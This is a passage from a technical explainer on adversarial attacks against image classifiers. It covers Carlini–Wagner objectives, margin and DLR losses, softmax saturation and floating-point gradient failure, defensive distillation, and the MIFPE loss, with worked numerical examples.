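Now f keeps falling until the target's logit leads every other logit by κ. In the example, κ = 1 moves the best point to (2.25, 2.75), where the logits of classes 1 and 2 are 4.5 and 5.5. The target's probability rises from just under 0.50 to 0.73, and the length of the change to the input rises from 0.71 to 1.06. For an untargeted attack, *Torchattacks* uses the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, again with a floor of −κ.

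Carlini and Wagner set κ = 0 when measuring the smallest change, and a larger value would have inflated their distances. A larger value is useful when the adversarial input has to work under conditions the optimiser did not model, such as on a different network. Because κ is a gap between logits, the same value can require different amounts of change to the input on different models. If a developer multiplies all the logits by ten, a lead of 1 takes a tenth of the previous change to the input.

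Even rounding to whole pixel values can undo an attack that stops at the decision boundary. When this happened, Carlini and Wagner changed one pixel value at a time until the target label returned, which always worked. Their success rates count only images that still worked after rounding.

### Other norms, results and cost

The L-infinity norm doesn't work well as the distance term because its gradient only penalises the pixel with the largest change, even if another pixel has changed almost as much. Reducing the largest change can make the other one the largest, so the search can swing back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise each pixel change by the amount it exceeds a threshold τ. The threshold starts at 1, and whenever all the changes fit beneath it, the attack lowers it by 10% and runs again. The attack stops when it can no longer keep every change below the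 threshold.

They also built a version for the L0 norm, which counts how many pixels change. It begins with an L2 attack on the whole image. It then multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of f with respect to that pixel to find the one that contributes least, restores that pixel to its original value, and keeps it fixed. The L2 attack runs again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution, and the process repeats until the attack fails. For both versions, c starts very low, at about 0.0001 for L0, and doubles after each failure.

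In the main experiments, all three versions succeeded on every image tested. On ImageNet, the untargeted L2 attack had an average distortion of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool, an earlier attack that repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker could use the easiest target, the averages were 0.17 and 0.85.

The advantage was smaller under L-infinity. Against random targets on CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.013, compared with 0.014 for the iterative sign method. With the easiest target, the iterative sign method did better, at 0.0078 against 0.0092. This is an exception to their statement that their attacks found closer adversarial examples on every dataset and norm. Their L-infinity attack was also about ten times slower than the iterative sign method.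 These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the loss, since the attacks also differ in their optimisers and in how long they run.

### Seven objectives under the same optimiser

In a separate experiment, Carlini and Wagner tested seven candidates for the objective f on 1,000 MNIST instances, keeping the optimiser and the search fixed. They used 20 steps of binary search for c with 10,000 Adam iterations per step, or 200,000 iterations per target on each image. They note that Adam usually comes within 5% of its best value in the first 1,000 iterations, so most of the iterations were a precaution.

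The table gives the formulas as printed, where p is the vector of softmax probabilities and softplus(a) is log(1 + exp(a)), a smooth version of max(a, 0). Targets were chosen at random, and the mean L2 distortion covers only successful attacks. The "tanh" columns use the change of variables, and the "projected" columns move invalid pixels back into range after each step.

| Objective | Formula as printed | Mean L2, tanh | Success, tanh | Mean L2, projected | Success, projected |
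|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 − cross-entropy (class unclear) | 4.35 | 100% | 4.11 | 100% |
| f2 | max(max_{i≠t} p_i − p_t, 0) | 3.22 | 44% | 15.06 | 74% |
| f3 | softplus(max_{i≠t} p_i − p_t) − log 2 | 3.47 | 44% | 15.84 | 74% |
| f4 | max(0.5 − p_t, 0) | 4.03 | 55% | 7.60 | 71% |
| f5 | −log(2p_t − 2) (misprinted) | 3.58 | 100% | 3.47 | 100% |
| f6 | max(max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, 0) | 3.47 | 100% | 3.41 | 100% |
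| f7 | softplus(max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t) − log 2 | 3.53 | 100% | 3.43 | 100% |

The logit margin objective, f6, produced the least distortion of the objectives that always succeeded. The tanh substitution contributed little, since f6 produced slightly less distortion with simple projection than with the substitution.

Distortion figures are misleading without success rates. With the tanh substitution, f2 had a lower mean distortion than f6, but it failed on 56% of the instances, and those where it succeeded were probably easier. Under projection, f2 succeeded more often, and its mean distortion rose to more than four times that of f6.

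The clearest comparison is between f2 and f6, which differ only in that f2 uses probabilities and f6 uses logits. A confident classifier's probabilities are nearly flat around the original image, because a probability close to 0 or 1 barely changes with its logit. The weight c on f2 therefore has to be very large to overcome the distance term. Closer to the boundary, the probabilities change quickly, and the same c makes the distance term negligible.

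Carlini and Wagner measured this effect for f1 and f4. The average gradient of f1 was about 2^−20 around the original image and 2^−1 at the closest adversarial example, about 500,000 times larger. For f4, the average value of c was a million. In contrast, the target's logit changed almost linearly along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A value of c that works for f6 at the start of the search therefore still works near the end.

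### Errors in the printed objectives

Two of the paper's formulas cannot be used as printed. In f5, p_t is at most 1, so 2p_t − 2 is never positive and its logarithm is undefined. The experiment must have used another formula, since the paper reports 100% success. One possibility is −log(2p_t), which is zero when p_t = 0.5, but the paper does not confirm this.

It is unclear which class the cross-entropy in f1 refers to. The formula uses the subscript t, which a University of Idaho lecture, *Lecture 4 Evasion Attacks against White box Models* (2024), takes to mean the target. Minimising 1 minus the cross-entropy to the target would push the input away from the target, so the sign would be wrong. The accompanying note instead defines the loss with the subscript s, for the correct class. That fits the paper's explanation that f1 performs poorly because its gradient is tiny at the original image,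 where cross-entropy to the target usually has a large gradient. But a loss that depends only on the correct class would not steer the attack towards a particular random target, so this reading does not explain why f1 succeeded every time.

Neither reading explains everything, so the f1 row shows only that some form of cross-entropy did worse than f6. The table does not support the stronger claim in the paper's text that cross-entropy was the worst of the seven objectives. f1 needed about 25% more distortion than f6, while f2 and f3 failed more often than they succeeded.

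Carlini later reused the equations on his website in *find bug in paper*, a test of whether language models can find mathematical errors. The answer key lists f1, f3, f4, f5 and f7 as violating the condition that f is zero or negative exactly when the attack succeeds, but gives no corrected formulas. The key is right about f4, because with more than two classes the target class can have the highest probability even when that probability is below 0.5. It appears to be wrong about f3 and f7, because softplus(a) is at most log 2 exactly when a is at most zero, so subtracting log 2 gives the required condition.

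The usual targeted cross-entropy, −log p_t, avoids the ambiguity in f1. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023) uses cross-entropy on ImageNet and the logit objective on MNIST.

In the main results, the finished L2 attack, which uses f6, has an average distortion of 1.76 on MNIST with random targets, about half of the 3.47 for f6 in the test of objectives. The finished attack also starts from several random points, but Carlini and Wagner report that this reduces distortion by only 12%. Since the paper does not explain the difference, the test is better evidence for the ranking of the objectives than for the distance to the nearest adversarial input.

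### The margin loss and its gradient

The same idea works in an untargeted attack with a fixed budget. The attacker runs PGD and maximises the margin loss:

margin loss = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

This is the negative of the logit margin. It is −2 in the running example and becomes positive when the classifier is wrong. The attack no longer needs κ or a search for c, because the projection keeps the change within the budget. Papers often call this the CW loss, so "CW" in a table of results may mean either PGD with this loss or the full minimum-distance attack. Results for PGD are normally given as robust accuracy at one budget, and results for the minimum-distance attack are given as distances.

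Croce and Hein point out that the margin loss, unlike cross-entropy, relates directly to the classifier's decision. Any input with a positive loss is misclassified, and if the permitted region contains an adversarial input, the highest loss in that region is positive.

The gradient with respect to the logits is simple. Let r be the strongest rival, the wrong class with the largest logit:

- true class y: −1
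- strongest rival r: +1
- every other class: 0

By the chain rule, the input gradient is ∇_x z_r − ∇_x z_y. In the example, this is (0, 2) − (2, 0) = (−2, 2), so the attack lowers the first feature and raises the second, as the cross-entropy attack does. The absolute values of the gradient with respect to the logits always sum to 2, compared with 2(1 − p_y) for cross-entropy, which is 0.25 in the example.

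The margin loss has a gradient of constant size only with respect to the logits. The network's layers still determine how strongly each logit responds to the input, and if they block the gradient, changing the loss to the margin loss cannot restore it.

The drawback of this simplicity is that the gradient switches abruptly whenever the strongest rival class changes. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) found these gradients unstable in adversarial training and objected that the loss ignores information in the remaining logits. An attack may also use its steps on the strongest rival when another class would have been easier to reach. Some attacks use only a single logit, for instance by lowering the largest or raising the smallest, as *Adversarial Attacks on Hyperbolic Networks* (2024) describes.

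### The DLR loss

Multiplying all the logits by ten turns a margin loss of −2 into −20. This is usually harmless with sign steps, because the gradient also grows tenfold and its signs don't change. It matters in the Carlini–Wagner attack, where the right value of c becomes ten times smaller. Croce and Hein warn that, in principle, an extreme rescaling could make the gradients of the margin loss useless.

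Their alternative is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, loss. If z_(1), z_(2) and so on are the logits from largest to smallest, then:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

The numerator, with its minus sign, is the margin loss. The denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, DLR is −(6 − 4) / (6 − 1) = −0.4. Multiplying the logits by ten gives −20/50, which is still −0.4.

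Adding a constant to every logit has no effect either, because the numerator and denominator are both differences and the constant cancels in each. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number scales both differences equally, so the ratio stays the same. The gradient with respect to the input is also unchanged:

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Its input gradient | Margin loss | Its input gradient | DLR | Its input gradient |
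|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4, 1, −1) | 0.13 | (−0.245, 0.232) | −2 | (−2, 2) | −0.4 | (−0.32, 0.48) |
| times 0.1 | 1.07 | (−0.128, 0.052) | −0.2 | (−0.2, 0.2) | −0.4 | (−0.32, 0.48) |
| times 10 | 0.000000002 | (−0.00000004, 0.00000004) | −20 | (−20, 20) | −0.4 | (−0.32, 0.48) |

While the classifier is correct, DLR lies between −1 and 0. It becomes positive when the predicted label becomes wrong, and rises further as the true class's logit falls relative to the others. If the true class ranks below third, DLR exceeds 1. The loss is undefined if the three largest logits are equal.

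The denominator also affects how the loss ranks inputs. The logits (6, 4, 3.5, −1) and (6, 4, 1, −1) have the same margin loss, but their DLR losses are −0.8 and −0.4. Maximising the DLR loss therefore favours inputs where one wrong class has a much larger logit than the others over inputs where two wrong classes are nearly equal. Croce and Hein describe this as a bias towards changing the decision, since the attack needs only one wrong class to overtake the true one. Because the denominator contains the third-largest logit, the gradient also includes that class. For (6, 4, 1, −1), the gradient entries are −0.12 for the true class, 0.2 for the second class and −0.08 for the third, so the attack pushes the third class down as it raises the second.

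DLR is unaffected by shifting or rescaling the logits, which are the easiest changes to make by accident, but other transformations can change it while preserving the label. The classifier's decision depends only on which logit is largest, so applying the same increasing function to every logit leaves the decision unchanged. Cubing the logits in the example gives (216, 64, 1, −1), which keeps the label but changes DLR to about −0.71. Croce and Hein's claim that DLR has the same degrees of freedom as the decision is therefore too strong.

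The loss needs at least three classes because its denominator uses the third-largest logit. Using the second-largest instead would not help with two classes, because the numerator and denominator would be equal whenever the classifier is right. The loss would then be −1 for every such input and have no gradient. The margin loss does work for a two-class model.

The targeted form, for a chosen wrong class t, is:

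targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

The new denominator prevents the loss from becoming constant. If the attacker kept the old one and targeted the class in third place, the numerator and denominator would again be equal while the true class leads, and the attack would have no gradient. Averaging the third and fourth logits avoids this, provided that they differ, but it requires a model with at least four classes. In the example, the denominator is 6 − (1 − 1)/2 = 6, and targets 2, 3 and 4 have losses of about −0.33, −0.83 and −1.17.

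A positive value means that the target class has a higher logit than the true class. A third class may still have a higher logit than both, so the model won't necessarily predict the target. This doesn't matter in a robustness test, where any wrong label counts as a failure. AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD on the targeted loss with nine target classes, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

### Cross-entropy as a smoothed margin

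Cross-entropy and the margin loss are closely related. Ding and colleagues define a soft logit margin loss by replacing the largest rival's logit with a smooth approximation that includes all the rivals:

soft margin = log(sum_{j≠y} exp(z_j)) − z_y

The largest exponential dominates the sum, so the logarithm is close to the largest rival's logit when that rival is well ahead. In the example, the soft margin is −1.945 and the margin loss is −2. With K classes, the sum has K − 1 terms, none greater than the largest, and this gives two bounds:

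soft margin − log(K − 1) ≤ margin loss ≤ soft margin

The soft margin exceeds the margin loss by the most when all the wrong classes have equal logits. The difference is then log 9, or about 2.2, for ten classes and about 6.9 for ImageNet's thousand classes.

Cross-entropy follows from the soft margin in two steps. First, separate the true class from the others in the logarithm:

−log p_y = log(exp(z_y) + sum_{j≠y} exp(z_j)) − z_y

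Then move −z_y inside the logarithm by dividing both terms by exp(z_y):

−log p_y = log(1 + exp(soft margin))

In the example, log(1 + exp(−1.945)) is 0.134, the cross-entropy from the first row of the table. The function log(1 + exp(x)), called softplus, always increases with x, so cross-entropy and the soft margin rank any set of inputs in the same order.

The cross-entropy limits of log 2 and log K correspond to soft margins of zero and log(K − 1). By the two bounds, the margin loss is negative when the soft margin is below zero and positive when it is above log(K − 1).

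Differentiating the formula gives the result that Ding and colleagues prove for the gradients:

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p_y) × gradient of the soft margin

The soft margin's gradient has an entry of −1 for the true class and positive entries for the wrong classes, which sum to 1. In the example, the gradient is (−1, 0.946, 0.047, 0.006), compared with (−1, 1, 0, 0) for the margin loss. Multiplying the soft margin's gradient by 1 − p_y = 0.125 gives the cross-entropy gradient.

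Cross-entropy differs from the margin loss in two ways. It includes every rival class, which can change the direction of the gradient, and it multiplies the gradient by 1 − p_y, which changes only its length. PGD's usual steps don't depend on that length, so PGD takes the same steps with cross-entropy as with the soft margin, as long as the gradient does not round to zero. The length matters in the Carlini–Wagner attack, which balances the gradient against the distance term.

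Including every rival can lead an attack to the wrong input even when the arithmetic is exact. The earlier example from Robey and colleagues had two permitted changes, of which only the second fooled the classifier:

| Probabilities | Label | Cross-entropy | Soft margin | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25) | right | 1.35 | 1.05 | −0.04 | −1 |
| (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0) | wrong | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.04 | just above 0 |

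Cross-entropy and the soft margin rank the first input higher because its wrong classes have more total probability. The margin loss and DLR rank the second input, the adversarial one, higher. DLR separates the two most clearly, giving the first input the lowest value a correctly classified input can have.

Ding and colleagues use the soft margin to estimate how far a training image lies from the boundary. They run PGD at one budget, then search along the line from the original image to the perturbed one for the point where the soft margin is zero. This requires no constant c. The soft margin reaches zero when the true class's probability falls to one half. The classifier may still be right at that point, so the shortest change that brings the soft margin to zero is never longer than the shortest change that alters the label.

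For a targeted attack, cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(soft margin)), with the target in place of the true class. In the test of seven objectives, f7 applies the same outer function to the ordinary margin and subtracts log 2. Because subtracting a constant does not affect the gradient, f7 has the same gradient as cross-entropy to the target with only the strongest rival included. Its average distortion was 3.53, compared with 3.47 for f6, so passing the margin through softplus made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues also report similar results from log-probability and logit losses in their captioning attack.

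Small gradients are a reason to optimise the logits instead of cross-entropy mainly in untargeted attacks, because the cross-entropy gradient in a targeted attack starts large and shrinks only as the target class gains probability.

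## When the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

The gradient of cross-entropy contains the factor 1 − p_y, so it shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident in the true class. A small gradient rarely stops an attack unless the computer's limited precision rounds away part or all of it. When that happens, the attack finds few adversarial inputs, and the classifier looks robust even if it isn't.

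### Saturation

The softmax saturates when one logit is so much larger than the others that its probability is practically 1. Raising that logit further has almost no effect on any probability. The derivative of the probability p_i with respect to its own logit is p_i(1 − p_i), which is 0.25 when p_i is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p_i is 0.999.

Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) illustrate this in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* with three altered copies of a photograph of an arctic fox. ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, labelled all three "radio" with a confidence of 1, although their largest logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. No image in the ImageNet validation set produced a logit above about 52. Ozbulak et al. made the copies by following the gradient of the "radio" logit. A targeted cross-entropy attack would have stalled much earlier, because its gradient reaches zero once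 the target's probability rounds to 1.

A targeted attack runs into saturation only after it has succeeded, but an untargeted attack often runs into it at the first step.

### Small gradients and damaged gradients

FGSM and PGD do not use the gradient's length, so in exact arithmetic they would take the same steps however small 1 − p_y became. L-BFGS uses the length and may stop when the gradient is tiny.

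Most neural networks run in 32-bit or lower-precision arithmetic. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits and can be as small as about 10^−45. It can therefore store 0.000000002 accurately, but 0.999999998 rounds to 1. This loss of digits is called rounding error. Underflow occurs when a number is too small to store and becomes zero.

Enlarging the logits can produce both errors in the four-class example at x = (3, 2). The table applies to code that subtracts the largest logit before taking exponentials, which is the usual way to avoid overflow.

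| Logits multiplied by | Gap between top two | Exact input gradient | Input gradient in 32-bit arithmetic | Sign step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (−0.245, 0.232) | (−0.245, 0.232) | (−, +) |
| 8 | 16 | (−1.8 × 10^−6, 1.8 × 10^−6) | (−1.9 × 10^−6, 1.8 × 10^−6) | (−, +) |
| 10 | 20 | (−4.1 × 10^−8, 4.1 × 10^−8) | (1.9 × 10^−21, 4.1 × 10^−8) | (+, +) |
| 100 | 200 | (−2.8 × 10^−85, 2.8 × 10^−85) | (0, 0) | none |

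Multiplying the logits by eight makes the gradient more than 100,000 times smaller. Its first entry then has a rounding error of about 6%, but the sign step is still correct.

When the logits are ten times larger, p_y rounds to exactly 1. The true class's entry in the logit gradient, p_y − 1, then becomes 0, which removes the term that should lower the first feature. Class 2 contributes nothing to this feature's gradient because its weight on the feature is 0. The rest of that gradient comes almost entirely from class 3, whose probability is about 2 × 10^−22, and has the wrong sign. It is about 20 trillion times smaller than the second feature's gradient, but a sign step moves both features by the same amount.

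The step (+, +) raises the logits of classes 1 and 2 equally, so the gap between them does not change. With a budget of 0.6, the attack ends at (3.6, 2.6), still in class 1, however many steps it takes, even though the adversarial input (2.4, 2.6) lies within the same budget.

An L2 attack would recover from the same damaged gradient. The normalized gradient is almost exactly (0, 1), so the attack raises only the second feature. Once that feature has risen by about 0.17, the gap is small enough for p_y to fall below 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and the missing gradient term returns.

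A random start can also make the sign-based attack succeed if it brings the two features close enough together. This occurs in about 37% of runs at a budget of 0.6, so at least one of ten restarts would succeed about 99% of the time. Restarts are less likely to help on images, where random changes to thousands of pixels largely cancel out and barely move the logits.

When the logits are a hundred times larger, the probabilities of all the wrong classes underflow to zero. The whole gradient is then zero, so PGD does not move from its starting point.

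The gap at which the errors begin depends on the number format. Yu and Xu give the thresholds for underflow in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (2023). The gap at which p_y rounds to 1 follows from the spacing of floating-point numbers near 1. The values in both columns apply when a single rival class holds nearly all of the remaining probability.

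| Number format | Gap at which p_y rounds to 1 | Gap at which the rival's probability becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.6 | 16.6 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 103.3 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 744.4 |

Yu and Xu write the gradient in terms of differences between logits, which eliminates p_y − 1, so their analysis does not show the earlier threshold. Code that computes p_y − 1 directly can go wrong well before underflow. Between the two thresholds, the gradient still has a term that raises the rival's logit, but the term that lowers the true class's logit is zero.

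Switching to 64-bit arithmetic fixes the example with logits ten times larger, where the gap is 20. With logits a hundred times larger, it only replaces a zero gradient with the misleading step (+, +). The margin loss and DLR avoid both problems because they don't use exponentials.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of this failure is a defence called defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed for image classifiers. It changes the softmax by dividing every logit by a constant T, called the temperature:

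p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

A higher temperature gives more even probabilities. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, with the temperature set to a high value such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. These "soft labels" might say that a digit is 80% likely to be a 7 and 20% likely to be a 1.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, still at the high temperature.
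4. Use the second network with the temperature set to 1.

Soft labels were meant to reduce overfitting and remove the blind spots where adversarial inputs lie. But the change of temperature also increases the logits that reach the softmax. During training, the softmax receives z/100, so the network has to produce logits about 100 times larger to reach the same confidence. When the temperature drops to 1, the softmax receives these larger logits undivided. Carlini and Wagner measured the mean L1 norm of the logits, the sum of their absolute values, as 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100, an 83-fold increase.

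Attacks that had worked well then appeared to fail. The defence was reported to cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner list the original MNIST results by temperature, with attack success falling from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Growing logits would also produce this steady fall, because the gradient would underflow on more and more images, but at the time it looked like evidence that more distillation made a network more robust.

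Carlini and Wagner's own attack, which optimises the logits, succeeded on every image they tested under all three norms. The table compares its average distortion on ordinary and distilled networks for randomly chosen target classes. The L0 figures count the pixels changed.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
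| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

They conclude that distillation added almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 and L-infinity distances rose by about 80%. The changes to the images were still small, since an L-infinity distance of 0.023 is about 6 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit pixel. Distillation may have made the CIFAR-10 network slightly harder to fool, but by much less than an attack success rate of 0.5% implied.

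### Why the earlier attacks failed

L-BFGS failed on distilled networks because the gradient of the softmax output was almost always zero, so the optimiser stopped. Carlini and Wagner found that they could fix this either by replacing cross-entropy with their logit objective or by keeping cross-entropy and dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T before the softmax, which undid the change of scale caused by distillation. Since the second fix changes nothing else, its success is good evidence that L-BFGS had failed for numerical reasons.

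The low success rates came from the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount. At each step, it searches for a pair of pixels whose change will raise the target class's score and lower the combined score of all other classes. The version Papernot and colleagues used against distillation took these scores from the softmax probabilities, so it failed for the same reason as L-BFGS.

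Carlini and Wagner (2016) had already repaired this attack in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They divided the logits by T, took the gradient of the resulting probabilities, and made two small changes to how the attack chose pixels. Against a distilled network, the modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and needed about 45 pixels. They caution that the comparison is not entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

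Using logits does not guarantee success. The original version of JSMA took its scores from the logits, and it also failed on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to JSMA treating every change in a logit as equally important. If changing a pixel raises the least likely class's logit from −100 to −90, that class's probability remains practically zero. JSMA still counts the rise against the pixel, and may reject it even if changing it would also have raised the target's logit by 10.

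"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" adds that JSMA gives every class's logit equal weight, however unlikely the class, and that distillation magnifies this weakness by enlarging the logits. Enlargement alone cannot be the reason, because if every logit were exactly 100 times larger, all of JSMA's scores would grow by the same factor and it would choose the same pixels in the same order. Distillation must also have changed the logits relative to one another, perhaps by making those of unlikely classes more variable. The Carlini–Wagner objective avoids the problem because it compares the target's logit only with the largest logit among the other classes.

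The fast gradient sign method's failure on distilled networks is harder to explain. Carlini and Wagner report that it failed at first because its gradients were almost always zero. Dividing the logits by T should have restored the gradients, but distillation remained effective against this attack, and Carlini and Wagner do not explain why. The method was already weak on the ordinary MNIST network, where it reached a random target on only 42% of images. A single step also depends on the loss staying roughly linear over the whole distance, and distillation may have changed that. The method's failure is little evidence of robustness, since stronger attacks succeeded on every image.

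### Do simple targeted attacks get through?

Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, dispute the usual account that defeating distillation took a sophisticated attack. They argue that any simple targeted attack on cross-entropy can do so, because confidence in the true class removes the untargeted gradient but not the targeted one. In the example with logits a hundred times larger, the gradient of the targeted loss for class 2 with respect to the logits is (1, −1, 0, 0) in 32-bit arithmetic. The attack moves against this gradient, in the direction (−, +), and reaches class 2 at a budget of 0.6.

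Katzir and Elovici tested this on a network distilled at T = 30 to distinguish two randomly chosen MNIST digits. Its logits were about 15 times larger than an ordinary network's. The one-step and iterative sign methods mostly failed when they attacked the true label, but both succeeded when they targeted the other digit. The paper plots the logits before and after each attack for a single pair of digits and doesn't report success rates.

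With only two classes, leaving one means entering the other, so in exact arithmetic the targeted and untargeted losses have gradients in the same direction. The gradients differ only in length, by a factor of exp(gap). A sign-based attack should therefore take identical steps with either loss, so the difference in the plots must come from rounding error.

Another of their experiments supports the same explanation. They trained one network without a teacher, using the ordinary labels and a high temperature, then set the temperature to 1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this network matched full distillation in accuracy and resistance to attack. Soft labels therefore contributed little, and the apparent robustness came mainly from the change in temperature.

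Their findings conflict with Carlini and Wagner's report that L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method initially failed, because both of those attacks were targeted. How the code computed cross-entropy may account for part of the conflict. The derivative of the target's probability p_t with respect to its logit is p_t(1 − p_t). Taking the logarithm divides this by p_t, leaving 1 − p_t, which is near 1 at the start of the attack. Code that computes the loss directly from the logits cancels p_t algebraically. Code that computes p_t first and then takes its logarithm can fail, because the cancellation is impossible once p_t has underflowed to 0. Carlini and Wagner attribute the failures to a zero gradient in the softmax output, which suggests that their code computed p_t first. This would not explain why the fast gradient sign method still failed after they divided the logits by T.

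JSMA is also targeted, but Katzir and Elovici treat it as an exception. They say that part of the attack tries to reduce confidence in the true class, and that distillation removes the gradient for that part. This explanation can apply only to the version of JSMA that uses probabilities, because the version that uses logits does not compute a gradient through the softmax.

Two of the paper's conclusions go beyond its evidence. It claims to prove that distillation can completely protect against untargeted attacks. The proof shows that one gradient becomes very small, but an untargeted attacker can avoid this by dividing the logits by T or using the margin loss. The paper also claims that blocking targeted attacks would destroy a network's ability to learn, because the attacks and learning rely on the same gradient. That argument covers only the gradient with respect to the logits, while an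 attack also needs a useful gradient through the rest of the network. Adversarially trained networks are a counterexample. They learn to classify images, yet in Croce and Hein's tests, many still classified about half of CIFAR-10 images correctly after targeted attacks on nine classes.

### Rescaling the logits of one network

Distillation changes both the training procedure and the size of the logits. To isolate the effect of size, Croce and Hein took a CIFAR-10 classifier already trained by Atzmon and colleagues and divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. All four versions have the same true robustness. Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images at ε = 0.031 and counted the gradient entries that were exactly zero.

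Without rescaling the logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD barely reduced accuracy. Dividing the logits by a large enough constant restored the gradient and reduced the measured robust accuracy considerably. Auto-PGD adjusts the step size but still needs a gradient to follow, so it does not solve the problem. In Croce and Hein's main tests on the original network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack ensemble reduced it to 40.22%.

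On the same network, Yu and Xu measured gaps between the two largest logits of several thousand to about 25,000, far above even the 64-bit threshold of 744. Dividing these gaps by 10 would still leave most of them in the hundreds or thousands, whereas dividing by 1,000 would reduce a gap of 5,000 to 5.

Some classifiers have large logits by design. CLIP, an image–text model from OpenAI, compares an image with a written description of each class. It measures their cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1, and multiplies it by a learned scale of up to 100. At a scale of 100, p_y rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic when the best label leads by about 0.17 in similarity. In 16-bit arithmetic, a lead of about 0.08 is enough.

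An attacker with white-box access could divide the logits by that scale, but removing all of it would leave similarities so close together that the softmax would give every class nearly the same probability. With a thousand classes, the attack would then mostly raise the logits of classes that have little chance of becoming the top prediction. A fixed divisor that suits one image may also be wrong for another, or for the same image later in the attack, when the gap has narrowed.

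### MIFPE: setting the scale at every step

Yu and Xu's solution is a loss called MIFPE, for "minimising the impact of floating-point errors". It divides the logits by the current gap between the two largest, which they call Δ, and then applies ordinary cross-entropy:

MIFPE loss = cross-entropy of (t·z / Δ) against the true label, with t = 1

The gap after rescaling is always t, so the softmax cannot saturate while the true class has the largest logit. In the example, Δ = 2 and the rescaled logits are (3, 2, 0.5, −0.5), with probabilities of about (0.68, 0.25, 0.06, 0.02). The input gradient is (−0.307, 0.231). Making all the logits ten or a hundred times larger scales Δ by the same factor, so the probabilities and the gradient do not change.

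The code must treat Δ as a constant (detach it) when it computes the gradient. With two classes, the rescaled gap is 1 for every correctly classified input, so the loss is always log(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.31. If the code also differentiated through Δ, the gradient would therefore be zero.

This also means that the loss is a poor measure of progress. With two classes, it stays at 0.31 as the attack approaches the boundary, then jumps to 1.31 when the label changes. With more classes, it can vary before the label changes, but mainly because the other logits move relative to the top two. The logit margin is a better measure of progress. This also matters for Auto-PGD, which uses changes in the loss to decide when to halve its step size.

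Yu and Xu's 100-step attack on Atzmon and colleagues' network left a robust accuracy of 79.12% with cross-entropy, 40.06% with MIFPE and 40.07% with the margin loss. When the size of the logits is the main problem, correcting their scale works about as well as avoiding the softmax.

MIFPE also strengthened attacks on networks whose gaps were too small for underflow. For example, a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, had gaps no larger than 10, yet changing from cross-entropy to MIFPE lowered its robust accuracy from 55.21% to 53.22%. Yu and Xu attribute this to rounding. They calculate that the relative error in the gradient is smallest when the gap is about 1 and grows as the gap approaches 0, so the gradient may become less accurate as an attack nears the boundary.

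They tested the idea by running the attack several times, each time holding the rescaled gap at a different value. The attack was strongest when the gap was near 1 and weaker on either side, a pattern that resembled that of the rounding error. They also compared cross-entropy with MIFPE on images where only MIFPE succeeded. With cross-entropy, the logit margin quickly fell close to zero and then stayed positive, while with MIFPE it continued smoothly below zero.

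The same paper contains evidence against this explanation. Yu and Xu repeated the attacks in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and the robust accuracy measured by ordinary PGD hardly changed. Moving from 16 to 64 bits makes rounding errors trillions of times smaller, so most of the failures near the boundary should have disappeared if rounding had caused them. Yu and Xu conclude instead that higher precision is not a practical remedy.

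Rescaling also changes which wrong classes the attack raises, regardless of precision. In the example, class 2 has about 95% of the wrong classes' probability under ordinary cross-entropy and 77% under MIFPE. The larger t is, the more the weight concentrates on the strongest wrong class. Near the boundary, where the gap is small, MIFPE enlarges the logits and so concentrates the weight, while ordinary cross-entropy may keep raising several classes at once. That fits the failed attempts in which Xia and colleagues found no dominant wrong class.

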